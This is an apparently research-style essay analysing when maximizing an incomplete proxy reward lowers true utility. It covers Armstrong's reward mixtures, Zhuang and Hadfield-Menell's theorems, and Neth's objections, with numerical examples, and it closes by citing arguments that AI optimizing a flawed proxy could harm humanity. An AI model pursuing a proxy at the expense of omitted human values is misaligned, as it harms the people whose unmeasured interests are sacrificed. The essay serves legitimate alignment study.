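His argument requires the rewards to be mutually exclusive, meaning one is always zero when the other isn't. Suppose someone cares only about turns in the right square and must approve a policy before finding out which reward the robot considers likelier. The odds are even between the two rewards. If the robot always pursues the likelier reward, this person has an even chance of getting all the turns. If it splits its time evenly, the person is certain to get half of the turns, minus those spent crossing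 the center. When rewards are linear, an even chance of 100 points is worth the same as 50 points for certain, so the first policy is better for this person because it loses no turns to crossing. The person would object only after learning that the robot considered the other reward likelier.

This argument fails if returns diminish, because 50 points' worth of turns for certain is then better than an even chance of twice as many. In Armstrong's version, which he describes as almost linear, the next turn in a square earns 1/(log n + 1) after the robot has spent n turns there. With natural logarithms, a turn is worth 0.18 after 100 turns and 0.13 after 1,000. He also discounts later turns slightly, because otherwise there would be no best plan. As long as neither probability is zero, the best plan now visits both squares infinitely often.

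A robot can meet that description and still neglect one of the squares for a very long time. If it were 99% sure of the left square, the next turn there would remain more valuable than a first turn on the right for more than 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish faster produce a more even split. Suppose the robot has 100 turns, crossing is free, and the total value of the turns in each square is the square root of their number. If it is 50.1% sure of the left square, it should spend 50.2 turns there, whereas with linear rewards it would spend all 100. If it is 75% sure, it should spend 90, which matches the row for an elasticity of 2 in the table above because the probabilities act as weights.

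Armstrong concludes that people fear extreme optimization partly because they know implicitly that what they value has diminishing returns, while the examples they reason about are linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun seems worse to them than one with both. As a rough test, he proposes that if two small changes to the world cancel out in value, making both a million times larger will typically leave the world much worse. Under linear utility, the larger changes would still cancel out.

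This explains why a compromise seems better than a gamble, but omitting something from the proxy can still do harm when utility is linear. The person who cared about the right square accepted the policy because both rewards were equally likely to be the favorite. If the department always chooses the measure that is easiest to count, someone who values quality has no chance of seeing it favored. In the linear department, where true utility is x + 3y, that person is worse off from the first hour moved.

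Armstrong allows for this by attaching four conditions to his reassurance. The agent should maximize a probability-weighted mix of the possible rewards instead of only the most likely one. The right reward should be among the possibilities and not lose probability for being complicated. All the rewards should be on a comparable scale, or the agent will concentrate on whichever is easiest to raise to high values. And if the right reward has diminishing returns, the learning process should include that fact. He considers the second condition the hardest to meet. An omitted attribute violates that condition, because no mix of rewards will protect quality if all of them ignore it.

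Even with linear rewards, an agent may prefer a compromise if a good one is available. Armstrong adds a square that earns 0.7 points under the left reward and 0.5 under the right one, and another square with these figures reversed. The first new square is worth 0.60 in expectation, more than the 0.501 from the original left square, so the robot settles there and earns points under both rewards. In another variant, one option earns 1.5 points under the left reward and −0.1 under the right, and the other option reverses these figures. The robot chooses the first, and scores lower under the right reward than if it had done nothing.

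He attributes the difference to the shape of the frontier between the two rewards. If the frontier bulges outward, it has good compromises, and small errors in the probabilities shift the outcome only slightly. If it is straight, a small error can move the outcome to the opposite end. A commenter on the post restated this as only strong beliefs justifying an extreme policy where the frontier bulges outward, while moderate beliefs are enough where it is straight or bends inward. The commenter expected real frontiers to have stretches of both kinds, with the bulging ones usually preventing the agent from concentrating on a single objective.

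An agent that overlooks diminishing returns assumes a frontier that is too flat. If the robot divides 100 turns between two rewards with linear returns, the possible outcomes form a straight line from 100 points for one reward to 100 for the other, and an even split gives 50 each. With square-root returns, spending all the turns on one reward gives 10 points, and an even split gives 7.07 each, compared with 5 each at the midpoint of a straight line between the two extremes.

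Armstrong liked this view but accepted a different correction from the comments. He had originally blamed the bad variant on a negative-sum interaction between the rewards. The commenter pointed out that the bad variant's payoffs total 1.4, compared with 1.2 for the helpful compromise, and suggested that the problem is how badly the losing reward does.

In another comment, a reader questioned whether an agent could ever meet the fourth condition, because the exact rate of diminishing returns may be hard to infer. The reader expected a wrong rate to cause slightly milder versions of the problems that come from ignoring diminishing returns. For the department with a weight of 0.75 on production, if the true elasticity is 0.5 and a planner assumes 2, the planner will choose 90 hours of production instead of 63, and true utility will be 30 instead of 53.6. A planner who assumed linear utility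 would choose 100 hours, and true utility would be 0.

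## Is strict concavity what creates the turning point?

Strict concavity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a turning point. The departments with diminishing returns had one and the linear departments didn't, but the linear departments also had a straight frontier. On other frontiers, linear utility can have a turning point, and so can utility with increasing returns. A strictly concave function may have none. The turning point comes where the omitted attribute starts to yield more true utility per unit of resource than the named one.

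### Sensitivity

This yield is the attribute's sensitivity. If U is true utility and C is the cost function, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define it as

sensitivity of x = (∂U/∂x) ÷ (∂C/∂x)

The numerator is the marginal utility of x, and the denominator is the marginal amount of resources x requires. If one more paper adds 6 units of true utility and takes 3 hours, the sensitivity is 2 units per hour.

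Suppose a department on its frontier raises x by one small unit. This takes ∂C/∂x from the budget, and y has to fall far enough to free that amount. Each unit of y frees ∂C/∂y, so the change in true utility is

∂U/∂x − ∂U/∂y × (∂C/∂x ÷ ∂C/∂y) = ∂C/∂x × (sensitivity of x − sensitivity of y)

The marginal cost in front of the bracket is positive, so true utility rises while x has the higher sensitivity and falls once y does.

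The sensitivity of x can fall as x grows because extra papers are worth less or because they take more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace overoptimization to "either decreasing marginal utility or increasing opportunity cost in each attribute". Strict concavity of true utility accounts for only the first. In the department that measured both attributes in hours, each extra hour of an attribute always took one hour of time, so the second reason didn't apply.

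### Linear utility on a curved frontier

Utility in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation system was linear because it was the sum of four attributes. Its peak came entirely from the budget, which limited the sum of the attributes' squares to 100.

In a version with two attributes, ad revenue x and community well-being y, true utility is x + y and the frontier is the quarter circle x² + y² = 100 with x and y nonnegative. The marginal cost of x is 2x, so its sensitivity is 1/(2x). Likewise, the sensitivity of y is 1/(2y).

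| x | y | True utility | Sensitivity of x | Sensitivity of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.95 | 10.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 9.95 | 1 | 10.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.00 | 0.05 | no limit |

One unit of well-being is worth one unit of ad revenue in every row, but the rate at which the system can exchange them changes. In the first row, a small increase in ad revenue reduces well-being by about a tenth as much, and in the third row by about ten times as much.

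The peak of 14.14 and the end state of 10 are the same as in the department with true utility √x + √y and 100 hours, because each attribute grows with the square root of the attention it gets. With a units of attention on ad revenue and b on well-being, true utility is √a + √b and the budget is a + b = 100, which is the department's problem with attention in place of hours. True utility is strictly concave and the frontier is straight when both are expressed in units of attention, but true utility is linear and the frontier is curved in units of revenue and well-being. Whether the peak comes from the utility function or from the frontier therefore depends on the choice of units.

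An anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper suspected that many of its results might be "just nonlinear warps" of results for linear utility, but guessed that this wasn't quite right. The reviewer recommended using linear utility and a convex feasible region throughout, to make the paper easier to follow.

The suspicion is correct if true utility is separable, meaning it has the form u(x) + v(y). We can then measure each attribute by the utility it contributes, which makes true utility linear and moves all the curvature into the frontier. The suspicion is wrong if the value of one attribute depends on the amount of the other, because changing the units of x and y separately can't turn true utility into a sum.

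### A turning point without any curves

A turning point can occur even without a curved frontier. Suppose a department has 30 staff days and 20 laboratory days. Each unit of x takes 1 staff day and 2 laboratory days, and each unit of y takes 3 staff days and 1 laboratory day. True utility is x + y.

The frontier consists of two straight segments, one from (0, 10) to (6, 8) and the other from (6, 8) to (10, 0). True utility rises from 10 at the first endpoint to 14 at the corner, then falls back to 10 at the other endpoint.

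Until x reaches 6, staff days are the bottleneck and the laboratory is partly idle. Another unit of x takes one staff day, which reduces y by a third of a unit, so true utility rises by two thirds. Beyond x = 6, the laboratory is the bottleneck. Another unit of x takes two laboratory days, which reduces y by two units, so true utility falls by one. In the end state, 20 of the 30 staff days are idle.

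This example has no diminishing returns, because each unit of an attribute always adds the same utility and takes the same resources. Only the bottleneck changes. x yields 1 per staff day and a half per laboratory day, while y yields a third and 1, so the order of the sensitivities reverses at the corner, where the bottleneck changes from one resource to the other.

This peak has no flat top, so the first unit past it lowers true utility as much as any later one. If a unit of x is worth w units of y, the peak stays at (6, 8) for every w between one third and 2, so its position depends little on how people weigh the attributes. True utility rises all the way to the end state when w is above 2 and falls from the first step when w is below one third. Linear utility gave all-or-nothing results in the earlier departments because their single resource produced a frontier with no corner.

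### Rising marginal utility

The utility function x²y² goes further, because its marginal utilities rise. With y held fixed, each additional unit of x adds more utility than the one before. *The Law of Demand versus Diminishing Marginal Utility* (Beattie and LaFrance, 2006) uses this function to correct a common belief among economics students that people buy less of a good at a higher price because its marginal utility diminishes. Economists have known since the early twentieth century that the law of demand doesn't require diminishing marginal utility, but Beattie and LaFrance report that this remains hard to teach.

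The table applies x²y² to a department with 100 hours and compares it with log x + log y, which is strictly concave. The logarithms are natural.

| Hours of x | Hours of y | x²y² | log x + log y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 810,000 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 6,250,000 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 810,000 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 9,801 | 4.60 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | no lower limit |

Both functions peak at 50 hours on the frontier because they rank the states in the same order. Doubling log x + log y and taking the exponential gives x²y², and neither operation changes which of two states scores higher. The break-even point is also the same for both, since finding it only requires comparing states with the starting state.

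The marginal utilities show the same thing. With 10 hours of x and 90 of y, they are 162,000 and 18,000 under x²y², and 0.1 and about 0.011 under the logarithms, a ratio of nine to one in both cases. Putting true utility on a different increasing scale multiplies both marginal utilities in a given state by the same positive number, so it can't change which is larger. Beattie and LaFrance make the corresponding point about a shopper, who spends half the budget on each good for any positive exponent shared by the two goods. Marginal utility falls if that exponent is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1.

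The scale affects the steepness of the fall. Under the logarithms, every hour taken from y lowers true utility by more than the last. Under x²y², the decline is fastest at about 79 hours of x, where an hour lowers true utility by roughly 192,000, and then slows down. The final hour lowers it by 9,801, less than 0.2% of the peak. The usual explanation of the turning point is that each further unit taken from the omitted attribute lowers true utility by more than the last. That is false for this stretch of the curve, but true utility still has a turning point.

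So strict concavity matters more for predicting how bad an overshoot will be than for predicting whether true utility will peak. Under strict concavity, a small loss just past the peak implies larger losses further on. A ranking of states can't support that prediction because it contains no information about the size of losses.

When marginal utility rises, true utility can fall first and then rise. Under x² + y², the department's true utility is 8,200 with 10 hours of x, 5,000 with 50 and 10,000 with 100. The best plan here is to specialize, whereas under x²y² each attribute makes the other more valuable, so a department that neglects either gets little from both.

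### Quasi-concavity

A weaker property than concavity separates x²y² from x² + y². Economists call it quasi-concavity. Border (2019), in *Quasiconvex Functions I*, a set of Caltech lecture notes, defines it by the condition that, for any two states a and b,

U(ta + (1 − t)b) ≥ min{U(a), U(b)} for every t between 0 and 1.

Quasi-concavity means that a mixture of two states is never worse than the worse of the two. Concavity is stronger because it requires the mixture's utility to be at least the weighted average of the two states' utilities. Every concave function is therefore quasi-concave, but many quasi-concave functions are not concave.

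The condition depends only on how utility ranks states, so it still holds after any increasing change of scale. *Disciplined quasiconvex programming* (Agrawal and Boyd, 2020) notes that the product xy is quasi-concave when neither attribute is negative. Squaring preserves the ranking of nonnegative values, so x²y² is quasi-concave there too. The sum x² + y² does not meet the condition, because the states (10, 90) and (90, 10) both score 8,200 but the state halfway between them scores 5,000.

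Quasi-concave true utility and a convex feasible set are enough to rule out a second peak. Let V(x) be the highest true utility of any feasible state with amount x. The proof starts with any two amounts and the best state for each.

1. Because the feasible set is convex, every mixture of these two best states is feasible.
2. Because true utility is quasi-concave, the mixture is at least as good as the worse of the two.
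3. The mixture contains an amount of x between the two original amounts, and V at that amount is at least as high as the mixture's true utility.

Between any two amounts, then, V never drops below the lower of its values at those two amounts. A curve that fell and later rose again would break this rule at the bottom of the dip. So V must either never fall, never rise, or rise to a peak and then fall. Agrawal and Boyd give the same list for quasi-convex functions, with rising and falling swapped.

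Any of these curves can contain flat stretches. Border gives the example of a function that equals 0 for negative x and x for positive x. The function has a local maximum at −1, since no nearby value is higher, but it rises later. True utility could also level off and then start rising again, so a flat stretch doesn't prove that it has reached its maximum.

The function has no flat stretches if it is strictly quasi-concave, meaning that a mixture of two different states is always strictly better than the worse one. Border proves that a local peak of such a function is the only best state. If another state were at least as good, every mixture of the two would be better than the peak, including mixtures as close to the peak as we like, so it wouldn't be a local peak.

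With two attributes and no waste, V is true utility along the frontier. With more attributes, V is the true utility of the best state available at each amount of x. An optimizer that doesn't choose those states can follow a path where true utility is lower than V and rises and falls much more.

The feasible set also has to be convex. Suppose a department wastes so much time switching between tasks that its frontier bends inward, following √x + √y = 10, and let true utility be x + y. True utility falls from 82 at (1, 81) to 50 at (25, 25), then rises to 100 at (100, 0), even though x + y is linear and therefore concave and quasi-concave. The same happens with the strictly concave √x + √y if the frontier bends inward sharply enough.

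### Diminishing returns and no turning point

A single-peaked curve can still rise all the way to the end state. Let true utility be

10 log(1 + x) + log(1 + y)

with x + y = B. Both attributes have diminishing returns, and the function is strictly concave. The first hour of y is worth about 1, however, while x is worth 10/(1 + x) at the margin. If the whole budget goes to x, its last hour is worth 10/(1 + B), which is at least 1 as long as B is 9 or less. A department with such a budget can maximize x without passing a turning point.

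With a larger budget, the two marginal utilities are equal at x = (9 + 10B)/11. The last column below gives the ideal proxy loss, the gap between the best state and the end state.

| Budget | Turning point | Ideal proxy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or less | none before the end state | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 91.7 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 909.9 | 3.57 |

Neither the proxy nor people's values change from row to row. A department with 9 hours could have maximized x for years without doing harm, and a grant that raised its budget to 100 hours would create a turning point. The proxy's good record would be genuine, but it would come from a time when the department had too few hours for x to reach seriously diminishing returns.

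The harm is modest in this example. If a department with 100 hours starts with 10 hours of x, its true utility rises from 28.5 to a peak of 47.5, then falls to 46.2 when x is maximized. A manager who maximized x would still get most of the possible gain.

The example depends on the first hour of y having limited value. Under √y or log y, the marginal utility of y grows without limit as y approaches zero, so even the smallest budget has a turning point. Whether a turning point exists therefore depends more on the value of the last remaining bit of the omitted attribute than on whether its returns diminish.

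### Attributes that interfere with each other

In every case so far, true utility rose before it fell. When attributes interfere with each other, it can fall first and rise later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule this out in one of their results by assuming that utility and cost are both separable. Their NeurIPS reviewer called separability an incredibly strong assumption and wanted them to write it out in the formulas.

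Imagine a street with 5 lanes, which a city can divide between traffic (x) and outdoor café tables (y). True utility is

3x + 3y − 0.1x² − 0.1y² − 0.4xy

Each extra lane of traffic or extra table adds less than the one before, with the number of the other held fixed. The last term represents interference, because traffic makes the tables noisy and people crossing to the tables slow the traffic.

| Lanes of traffic | Lanes of tables | True utility |
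|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 11.70 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 11.70 |
| 5 | 0 | 12.50 |

A street used only for traffic and a street used only for café tables are equally good, and an even split is the worst option. When the city turns a lane of tables into a lane of traffic, diminishing returns lower the marginal utility of traffic by 0.2, but having fewer tables to interfere with the cars raises it by 0.4. The marginal utility of traffic therefore rises by 0.2 overall.

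If the city starts with one lane of traffic and maximizes traffic, true utility falls from 11.70 to 11.25 and then climbs to 12.50. A trial that converted one lane would have shown a loss and led the city to give up. A small trial of a proxy is useful when true utility has a single peak, but can mislead in either direction when it doesn't.

Interference has to be strong enough to do this. If the coefficient on the last term is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the half-and-half street is best, with a true utility of about 13.1. At 0.2, every division of the lanes is equally good.

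*Continuous Submodular Function Maximization* (Bian, Buhmann and Krause, 2020) analyzes a quadratic function with the same curvature as this one, apart from a constant factor. The paper uses a strong notion of diminishing returns. For example, a thirsty traveler with a little water and a little soda gains more from an extra 50 ml of each than a traveler who already has plenty of both. For a smooth function, the condition requires that increasing any attribute never raises the marginal utility of that attribute or any other.

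The street meets this condition, but its utility function is not concave. Bian and colleagues show that their version of such a function curves downward in one direction and upward in another. On the street, true utility curves downward when traffic and tables increase together and upward when one replaces the other. Optimizing the proxy along a frontier replaces one with the other, so it moves in the direction where returns increase.

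This also shows why diminishing returns in each attribute and strict concavity are different claims. Strict concavity has to hold along every line between two states, including lines along which x rises and y falls. Checking the attributes one at a time, with the others held fixed, misses those lines. A strictly concave function could not produce the street's dip on a convex feasible set.

McGraw Hill's *The marginal rate of substitution*, a textbook note, derives a test that includes the interaction. It asks whether people need more and more x to make up for each further unit of y they lose. For two attributes with positive marginal utilities, this is so wherever

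2 × Uₓ × Uᵧ × Uₓᵧ − Uᵧ² × Uₓₓ − Uₓ² × Uᵧᵧ > 0

Here Uₓ and Uᵧ are the marginal utilities of the two attributes. Uₓₓ and Uᵧᵧ are the rates at which each marginal utility changes as its own attribute grows, and Uₓᵧ is the rate at which one attribute's marginal utility changes as the other attribute grows. If the inequality holds everywhere, true utility is quasi-concave.

Diminishing marginal utility makes Uₓₓ and Uᵧᵧ negative, so the second and third terms raise the total. The first term can outweigh them, whether they raise the total or lower it. It is negative for attributes that can replace or disturb each other, such as butter and margarine, and positive for those that go together, such as coffee and cream. On the half-and-half street, the total is −0.9 even though returns diminish. For x²y² at x = y = 1, returns increase and the total is +16. For x² + y² at the same point, returns also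 increase, but the attributes don't interact, so the first term is zero and the total is −16.

### Starting past the peak

Strict concavity also doesn't help a department that starts on its frontier but already past the peak. In Neth's example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, x + y, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. Each additional unit of either attribute doubles the resources that attribute requires. The best state has about 3.32 units of each and a true utility of 6.64, while maximizing happiness alone gives a true utility of about 4.25.

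If the starting state is (4, 2), on the frontier, true utility starts at 6 and falls immediately, because beauty is already four times as sensitive as happiness. Neth's own two examples start below the frontier, at (3, 3) and (2, 2). Maximizing happiness leads to the same end state from both, with a true utility of 4.25. This counts as a failure from (3, 3), where true utility starts at 6, but a small success from (2, 2), where it starts at 4.

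Optimization can plausibly start beyond the peak. An organization that has pursued the same proxy before begins each new campaign where the last one stopped, and may already have made the worthwhile trade-offs.

The table lists the possible shapes when nothing is wasted at the start and the sensitivities change order at most once. The fall followed by a rise requires a true utility function that isn't quasi-concave or a feasible set that isn't convex.

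| Higher sensitivity at the start | Higher sensitivity near the end state | Path of true utility | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | Rises to a peak, then falls | x + y on the quarter circle, from (1, 9.95) |
| x | x | Rises to the end state | 10 log(1 + x) + log(1 + y) with a budget of 5 |
| y | y | Falls from the first step | Neth's example from (4, 2) |
| Equal | Equal | Stays constant, if they are equal all the way | x + y on a straight frontier with equal costs |
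| y | x | Falls, then rises | The street with traffic and tables |

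## Does maximizing an incomplete proxy always end worse than it began?

No, people can end up better off even when an optimizer completely maximizes an incomplete proxy, if their starting state is poor enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove the narrower result that complete maximization leaves every omitted attribute at its minimum and, under certain conditions, also pushes true utility below any given level if that minimum is low enough.

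### What happens to the omitted attributes

Theorem 1 of their paper applies whenever the optimizer settles on an end state, and its proof takes a few lines. Suppose a department claims to have maximized its publication count, but the quality of its papers is still above the minimum.

1. The cost function rises with every attribute, so lowering quality slightly frees some resources.
2. The cost function is continuous, so a small enough increase in the number of papers fits within those resources.
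3. The proxy ignores quality and rises with the number of papers, so the new state scores higher.

The department therefore hadn't maximized its count after all.

This argument doesn't use true utility, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also applies to proxies that nobody values for their own sake. Even if papers matter only as a sign of good research, maximizing their number still drives quality to its minimum. Neth takes this to explain why a correlation between a proxy and what people value can disappear under optimization.

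### When the end state can be arbitrarily bad

Theorem 2 requires a compact set of states for every level of true utility, however low. The set consists of all states that the budget allows and that reach at least that level. In a space of attributes, a set is compact if it contains its own boundary and fits inside some finite box. True utility and cost are continuous in this model, so the set always contains its boundary, and the theorem only needs to require that it fit inside a finite box. The attributes' minimum values don't count toward this requirement. It is therefore met only if someone who could lower attributes forever would eventually have to break the budget or fall below the chosen level of utility.

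Suppose the condition holds and a proxy omits some attribute. For any level of true utility, maximizing the proxy leaves true utility at or below that level if the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, so the condition is both necessary and sufficient for this result.

Neth's example of happiness plus beauty, with 2ˣ + 2ʸ at most 20, meets the condition. Neither attribute can exceed 4.32, so if they add up to at least 4, neither can be below −0.32. All such states therefore fit in a small box. The table shows the end state when the proxy counts only happiness.

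| Minimum of beauty | Happiness in the end state | True utility in the end state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Happiness hardly rises after the second row, because the budget caps it, but the optimizer keeps reducing beauty to gain the last few hundredths of a point.

The same example shows how the proof works for a true utility level of 4. Among the states with a true utility of at least 4, one has the most happiness, because a continuous function reaches a maximum on a compact set. That state has 4.26 units of happiness and −0.26 of beauty. Lowering beauty a little further allows a little more happiness. The resulting state has more happiness than any state in the set, so its true utility must be below 4. If the minimum of beauty is below −0.26, an optimizer that maximizes happiness will eventually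 pass this point and stay beyond it.

Linear utility on a straight frontier fails the condition. Suppose true utility is 2x + y and the budget requires x + y to be at most 5, as in another of Neth's examples with the letters swapped. Replacing a unit of y with a unit of x raises true utility by 1. True utility is 10 at (5, 0) and 110 at (105, −100), so no finite box contains all the good states. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x does no harm here, but maximizing one that counts only y does unlimited harm if x can fall without limit, so failing the condition doesn't make every proxy safe.

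Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use Theorem 2 to explain why every pair of attributes in their recommendation system led to a loss. The explanation doesn't quite fit, because the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. That system's budget limits the sum of the squares of its attributes, so pushing diversity further below zero would use up attention. True utility in that system also can't fall below −20. The simulated losses are real, but they occur because the system starts in a good state, not because of the theorem.

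### Why strict concavity falls short

Checking compactness directly is awkward, so Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee it:

1. Each attribute's sensitivity (true utility gained per unit of resource) never rises as its amount grows, and tends to zero.
2. True utility and cost are both separable.
3. An attribute's marginal cost never falls below some fixed positive number.

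As the optimizer raises x and lowers y, the sensitivity of x approaches zero while that of y stays at least as high as it was. So beyond some point, moving each further unit of resource from y to x lowers true utility by at least a fixed amount. The condition on marginal cost keeps these losses from shrinking towards zero. An attribute's marginal utility is its sensitivity times its marginal cost, so if the marginal cost of y fell towards zero, further cuts in y might barely reduce true utility.

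Strict concavity makes marginal utility fall, but it may not fall far enough. Take the true utility function

3.5x − 0.5√(1 + x²) + 1.5y − 0.5√(1 + y²)

with x + y = 100. It is separable and strictly concave. As x grows, its marginal utility falls from nearly 4 towards 3. As y shrinks, its marginal utility rises from just over 1 towards 2. However far the optimizer goes, a unit of x is worth more than 3 and a unit of y less than 2, so every move adds more than 1. True utility is about 120 at (10, 90), 300 at (100, 0) and 1,300 at (1,100, −1,000). Returns diminish in both attributes the whole way, and maximizing x never does any harm.

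Compactness doesn't require strict concavity, since the happiness and beauty example is compact even though its true utility is linear. That example also violates the condition on marginal cost, because the marginal cost of beauty tends to zero as beauty falls. The conditions in Proposition 1 are therefore convenient to check, but some compact cases don't meet them.

### Many routes to one end state

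None of these results describes how true utility changes along the way. Suppose the world starts at (2, 2) in the happiness and beauty example, with a true utility of 4, and neither attribute can fall below zero. One optimizer might first use the spare budget to raise happiness, which lifts true utility to 6 at (4, 2), and then trade beauty for happiness until true utility falls to 4.25. Another might first destroy all the beauty, which lowers true utility to 2, and then raise happiness until true utility reaches 4.25. Both paths satisfy the model's assumptions and end at the same point.

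The more careful optimizer passes a turning point and loses most of the true utility it had gained, but still finishes slightly above its starting value. So the presence of a turning point doesn't determine whether maximizing a proxy ends badly.

Neth concedes that someone could answer results about the long run with Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but thinks it foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails.

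### What if things can't get that bad?

Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and Neth objects that it may not be able to. If beauty cannot fall below zero, maximizing happiness does harm starting from (3, 3) but a little good starting from (2, 2), although compactness holds in both cases. Starting from (2, 2) would end in a loss only if beauty's minimum were below −0.26, and compactness does not require it to be that low.

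Maximizing an incomplete proxy can even lead to the best feasible state. In a variant in a footnote by Neth, again with the letters swapped, true utility is 2x + y, and each amount of y takes eight times the resources of the same amount of x. The budget is still 20, neither attribute can be negative, and compactness still holds. The best feasible state has about 3.58 units of x and none of y, and maximizing a proxy that counts only x leads to that same state.

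Attributes differ in how low their minimum is. A paper can't be much worse than worthless to its readers, unless it misleads them. Well-being can plausibly fall far below zero, since a life full of pain may be worse than no experience. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about omitting well-being from a proxy than about omitting the originality of papers.

Neth also objects that compactness excludes every true utility function with a lower bound. If true utility never falls below some level, every state reaches that level, so the set in question contains everything the budget allows. That set is never compact, because an attribute can always be lowered further without breaking the budget. But a lower bound doesn't make proxies safe. Neth passes x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number to between 0 and 1. From (3, 3), maximizing happiness lowers the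 squeezed utility from 0.998 to 0.986, so the end state is worse than the start. Unbounded utility functions also cause trouble in decisions under uncertainty, where a tiny chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else.

This objection is especially strong against arguments from diminishing returns. If an attribute can fall without limit, and the utility it contributes is increasing and strictly concave throughout, that utility has no lower bound, because each further unit lost lowers utility by more than the one before. Anyone who assumes diminishing returns over the whole range must therefore accept that losses can be unlimited. The sigmoid avoids unlimited losses only because it flattens out at the bottom, where it is no longer concave.

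But much of Theorem 2 still holds if we require compactness only for the levels of true utility that interest us, because its proof of harm deals with one level at a time. With the sigmoid, compactness holds for every level above 0, so true utility will still end below 0.5, or 0.01, if the minimum of beauty is low enough. The objection about the minimum has no similar fix, because a real minimum may be too high for the theorem to apply.

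### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that take the minimum values as given. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in the end state, so the end state can't be one of the best. This makes the ideal proxy loss positive, but the end state may still be better than the start. For example, the world that starts at (2, 2) meets Minimal Balance, and maximizing the proxy raises its true utility.

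Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute start above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum be worse than the starting state. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that complete maximization makes things worse than they were at the start. The condition holds for the start at (3, 3) but not for the one at (2, 2).

The conditions also differ in how much they assume about the measurement of true utility.

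| Condition | What it implies about the end state | Rescalings of true utility it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | As bad as one likes, if an omitted attribute's minimum is low enough | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
| Minimal Balance | Not the best feasible state | Any that keeps the same states best |
| Actual Balance | Worse than the start | Any that keeps the order of states |

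Minimal Balance therefore makes sense even to someone who can identify the best states but can't rank the rest. Actual Balance requires a ranking, but not a measure of how much better one state is than another. Compactness is somewhat more robust than the table suggests. It still holds after cubing true utility, for example, and fails only under rescalings that give utility a lower bound, as the sigmoid does.

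Neth supports Minimal Balance with an analogy to bargaining. If each attribute were a person with a claim on a fixed budget, a reasonable agreement wouldn't leave everyone missing from the proxy with nothing. John Nash's bargaining solution fits this idea because it maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which ensures that everyone gains something. But true utility needn't work like a product. In the linear department where true utility was 3x + y, the best plan gave y nothing. The analogy therefore makes Minimal Balance plausible for attributes that can't easily replace one another, but gives it little support for other attributes.

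The argument for Actual Balance is that the present state of the world is at least somewhat well rounded, usually for some reason. This argument is more convincing for a functioning university than for a country in a famine, where almost any increase in food would be an improvement, regardless of what the measure left out.

With only two attributes, Actual Balance nearly assumes its conclusion. The best state with y at its minimum is the end state itself, so the condition holds exactly when the end state is worse than the start. With more attributes, the condition is stronger than necessary. For example, in the recommendation system where no attribute can fall below zero, maximizing the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality ends at a true utility of 14.14. The system could still reach 17.32 without community well-being, or without diversity, by dividing attention equally among the other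 three attributes. A start with a true utility of 16 therefore fails Actual Balance, even though maximizing this proxy would lower true utility to 14.14.

Even so, people can try to apply the condition without predicting the path optimization will take. They can ask whether the proxy leaves out something so important that no achievable gain elsewhere would make up for the largest possible loss of it.

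### Attributes that rise and fall together

Critics also object that Theorem 1 assumes the trade-off between attributes. Its proof needs an optimizer that can lower any attribute the proxy omits and use the freed resources to raise one it includes. But an agent chooses actions rather than attributes, and most actions affect many attributes at once, so many valued things move together in the states that are easy to reach. For example, hiring a good researcher gives a department both more papers and better ones.

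Suppose a department has ten grants, and each grant spent on a researcher adds one unit to the number of papers (x) and one to their quality (y). The department starts with six researchers and four unspent grants, at (6, 6). True utility is √x + √y, which is 4.90 at the start. If the department can only hire, maximizing the number of papers takes it to (10, 10), the best state it can reach. Theorem 1 fails here because dismissing a researcher to lower quality also lowers the number of papers.

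If the department learns to split finished papers into thinner ones, each grant it spends on splitting adds three units to the number of papers and removes one unit of quality. Splitting many papers without trouble from journals takes skill, so the department's skill limits how many grants it can use this way. The last column gives the largest weight quality can have in true utility, relative to the number of papers, without making the end state worse than the start.

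| Grants it can use for splitting | End state (x, y) | True utility with equal weights | Largest harmless weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 10) | 6.32 | no limit |
| 2 | (14, 6) | 6.19 | no limit |
| 3 | (16, 4) | 6.00 | 3.4 |
| 4 | (18, 2) | 5.66 | 1.7 |
| 5 | (20, 0) | 4.47 | 0.83 |

An unskilled department can safely use a proxy that ignores quality, however important quality is. The more skilled the department, the less quality must matter for the omission to be harmless. At full skill, the omission does harm even if quality counts only as much as the number of papers. The objection is therefore right about weak optimizers, but a proxy can safely contain less error as capability grows.

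A proxy's good record under weak optimizers is therefore only limited evidence that it will hold up under stronger ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that even if a proxy is positively correlated with its target across ordinary outcomes, the policy that maximizes the proxy may not maximize the target, though this doesn't make every proxy harmful. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on how often the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal takes extreme values. If extreme discrepancies are rare compared with extreme values of the goal, a very high score still indicates a good outcome. As they become more common, selecting for high scores increasingly selects for the discrepancy, until further optimization becomes useless and then harmful.

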